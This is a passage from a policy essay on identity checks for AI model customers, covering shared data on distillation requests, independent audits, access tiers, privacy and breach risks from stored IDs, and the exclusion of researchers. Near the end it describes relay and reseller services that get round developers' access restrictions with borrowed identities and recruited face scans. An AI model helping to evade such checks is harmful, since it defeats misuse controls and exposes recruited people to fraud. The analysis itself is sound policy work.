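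The shared data also has to suit the problem. One suggestion is to exchange hashed prompts, which are codes that let companies match identical text without revealing it. With an ordinary hash, changing one word produces a different code. The distillation requests that Anthropic described were similar but not identical, so ordinary hashes would have missed most of them. Payment details and network addresses would probably be more useful. An article in War on the Rocks said that companies and governments had no established channel for sharing such information in biology.

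An auditor with confidential access to a developer's records could do some of the checking that public archives allow in advertising. The auditor could sample accounts at random, including ones the developer had not flagged, and estimate how much misuse the developer caught and how many honest customers it banned. *Beyond Training* counts log access for regulators or auditors, under documented procedures, as part of tracing requests to customers.

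The obstacles to auditing are privacy, cost and competence. An annual audit can't examine logs that the developer deleted after 30 days, so auditors would have to take samples throughout the year. If the developer never retains a customer's data, auditors could check only that customer's account records. X says its auditors passed an ad archive that researchers found almost unusable, so whoever appoints the auditors should also set the tests. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes reported plans for an industry body similar to FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could hire people with the right skills, but its independence would be questionable if the companies it audited also ran it, and FINRA itself answers to a government regulator.

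**Checks scaled to capability.** A developer can leave most uses open and ask for more evidence when a customer wants a dangerous capability. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk, with criteria for deciding which users are legitimate. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for checking the users of such tools because software can't reliably predict what a biological design will do, so inspecting the content is not enough. It models these checks on banks' anti-money-laundering rules.

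Developers could base the trigger for a stricter check on volume of use or on subject matter. In a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer promises KYC screening for "users with high output needs". Egan and Heim also used volume in their proposed threshold for compute customers. Volume is a sensible trigger for distillation and large training runs, but it would miss both a propaganda operation that needed a dozen accounts and someone who wanted 20 answers about a pathogen. Those cases need a trigger based on subject matter, which the developer would have to identify correctly. Meta often failed to do this with political ads.

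Tiers would exclude some people with good reasons to want access. A university can vouch for its staff, but an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country may have nobody a developer would trust to vouch for them. Developers would also need to check that an institution that vouches for someone exists and still employs that person.

### Privacy, stolen data and exclusion

Political advertisers seek public attention, so requiring them to give their names is a modest demand. But many people ask chatbots about things they have told nobody else. An ID check can connect those conversations to a legal name, and some people would stop asking about an illness or a violent partner. A developer can reduce the harm by checking only users of certain capabilities and by keeping ID records with a different team from the one that reads flagged conversations. Users would still have to trust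 the developer to keep the records and conversations separate.

Critics also doubt that the checks are necessary. Avis (2026) pointed out in *Papers at the Front Door* that the security company CrowdStrike had traced a suspect in raids on South Korean banks without any ID check. The attacker had left his files open on the internet, including a request for an AI assistant to write him a CV listing the results of the raids. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence in its identification. The case shows that investigators have other sources, but a more careful criminal would have left much less evidence.

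Stored IDs are also worth stealing. *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* (Geudens, 2026) gives the example of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. In 2025 criminals bribed some of its overseas support staff and obtained images of customers' identity documents, along with contact details and partial social security numbers. Coinbase's chief executive said fewer than 1% of monthly users were affected. Those customers could not have prevented the theft, and the face on a stolen ID is much harder to replace than a password. The risk also lasts well beyond the service, because European and American rules require banks to keep identity records for five years after a customer leaves.

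Arlazarov (2026), in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, argues for systems in which other companies receive and store as little identity data as possible. An AI developer could delete the passport picture and keep a confirmation that the person passed. It would still need some record to detect the same person verifying 50 accounts. A coded version of the document number would be enough, though anyone who stole the code and its key might be able to work out the number.

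Good practice is unlikely to spread without clear rules. Bloomberg's *Vague Age Verification Laws Fuel Surge in ID Tech Vendors* (2026) found that 25 US states had laws requiring websites to check ages. Most required only "commercially reasonable" technology, and their requirements for accuracy, privacy and security varied widely. Dozens of vendors, many of which began by checking customers for banks, were helping companies interpret the laws. A law on AI customer checks could at least set a deadline for deleting identity data and specify who pays after a breach.

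People without an accepted document, and people whose country the developer does not serve, lose access even if they have done nothing wrong. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), the CISPA study of unofficial resellers, found that 187 research papers had used 17 of these services. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. The restrictions pushed this research onto services that sometimes substitute another model, so some of the published results may describe a model the authors never used.

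Anthropic lets people who fail its identity check try again, use a different government photo ID or ask staff to review the case, and people it bans can appeal. These options should help someone with a blurred photograph or a damaged licence, but not a professor in Shanghai, whom Anthropic excludes on purpose. Deliberate exclusion needs its own justification, and the security case for it is much weaker once an open-weight model can do the same work.

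The people recruited to provide face scans for relay services may lose the most. Qian warns that sellers can reuse the scans to open fraudulent bank accounts or invent employment records, leaving the recruit with the legal trouble. Stricter checks raise the price of a borrowed identity, which gives recruiters more reason to seek out people who need the money. Faster bans also encourage recruiting, because relay services need more identities to replace the banned accounts. Recruiters would lose business only if the whole trade became unprofitable.
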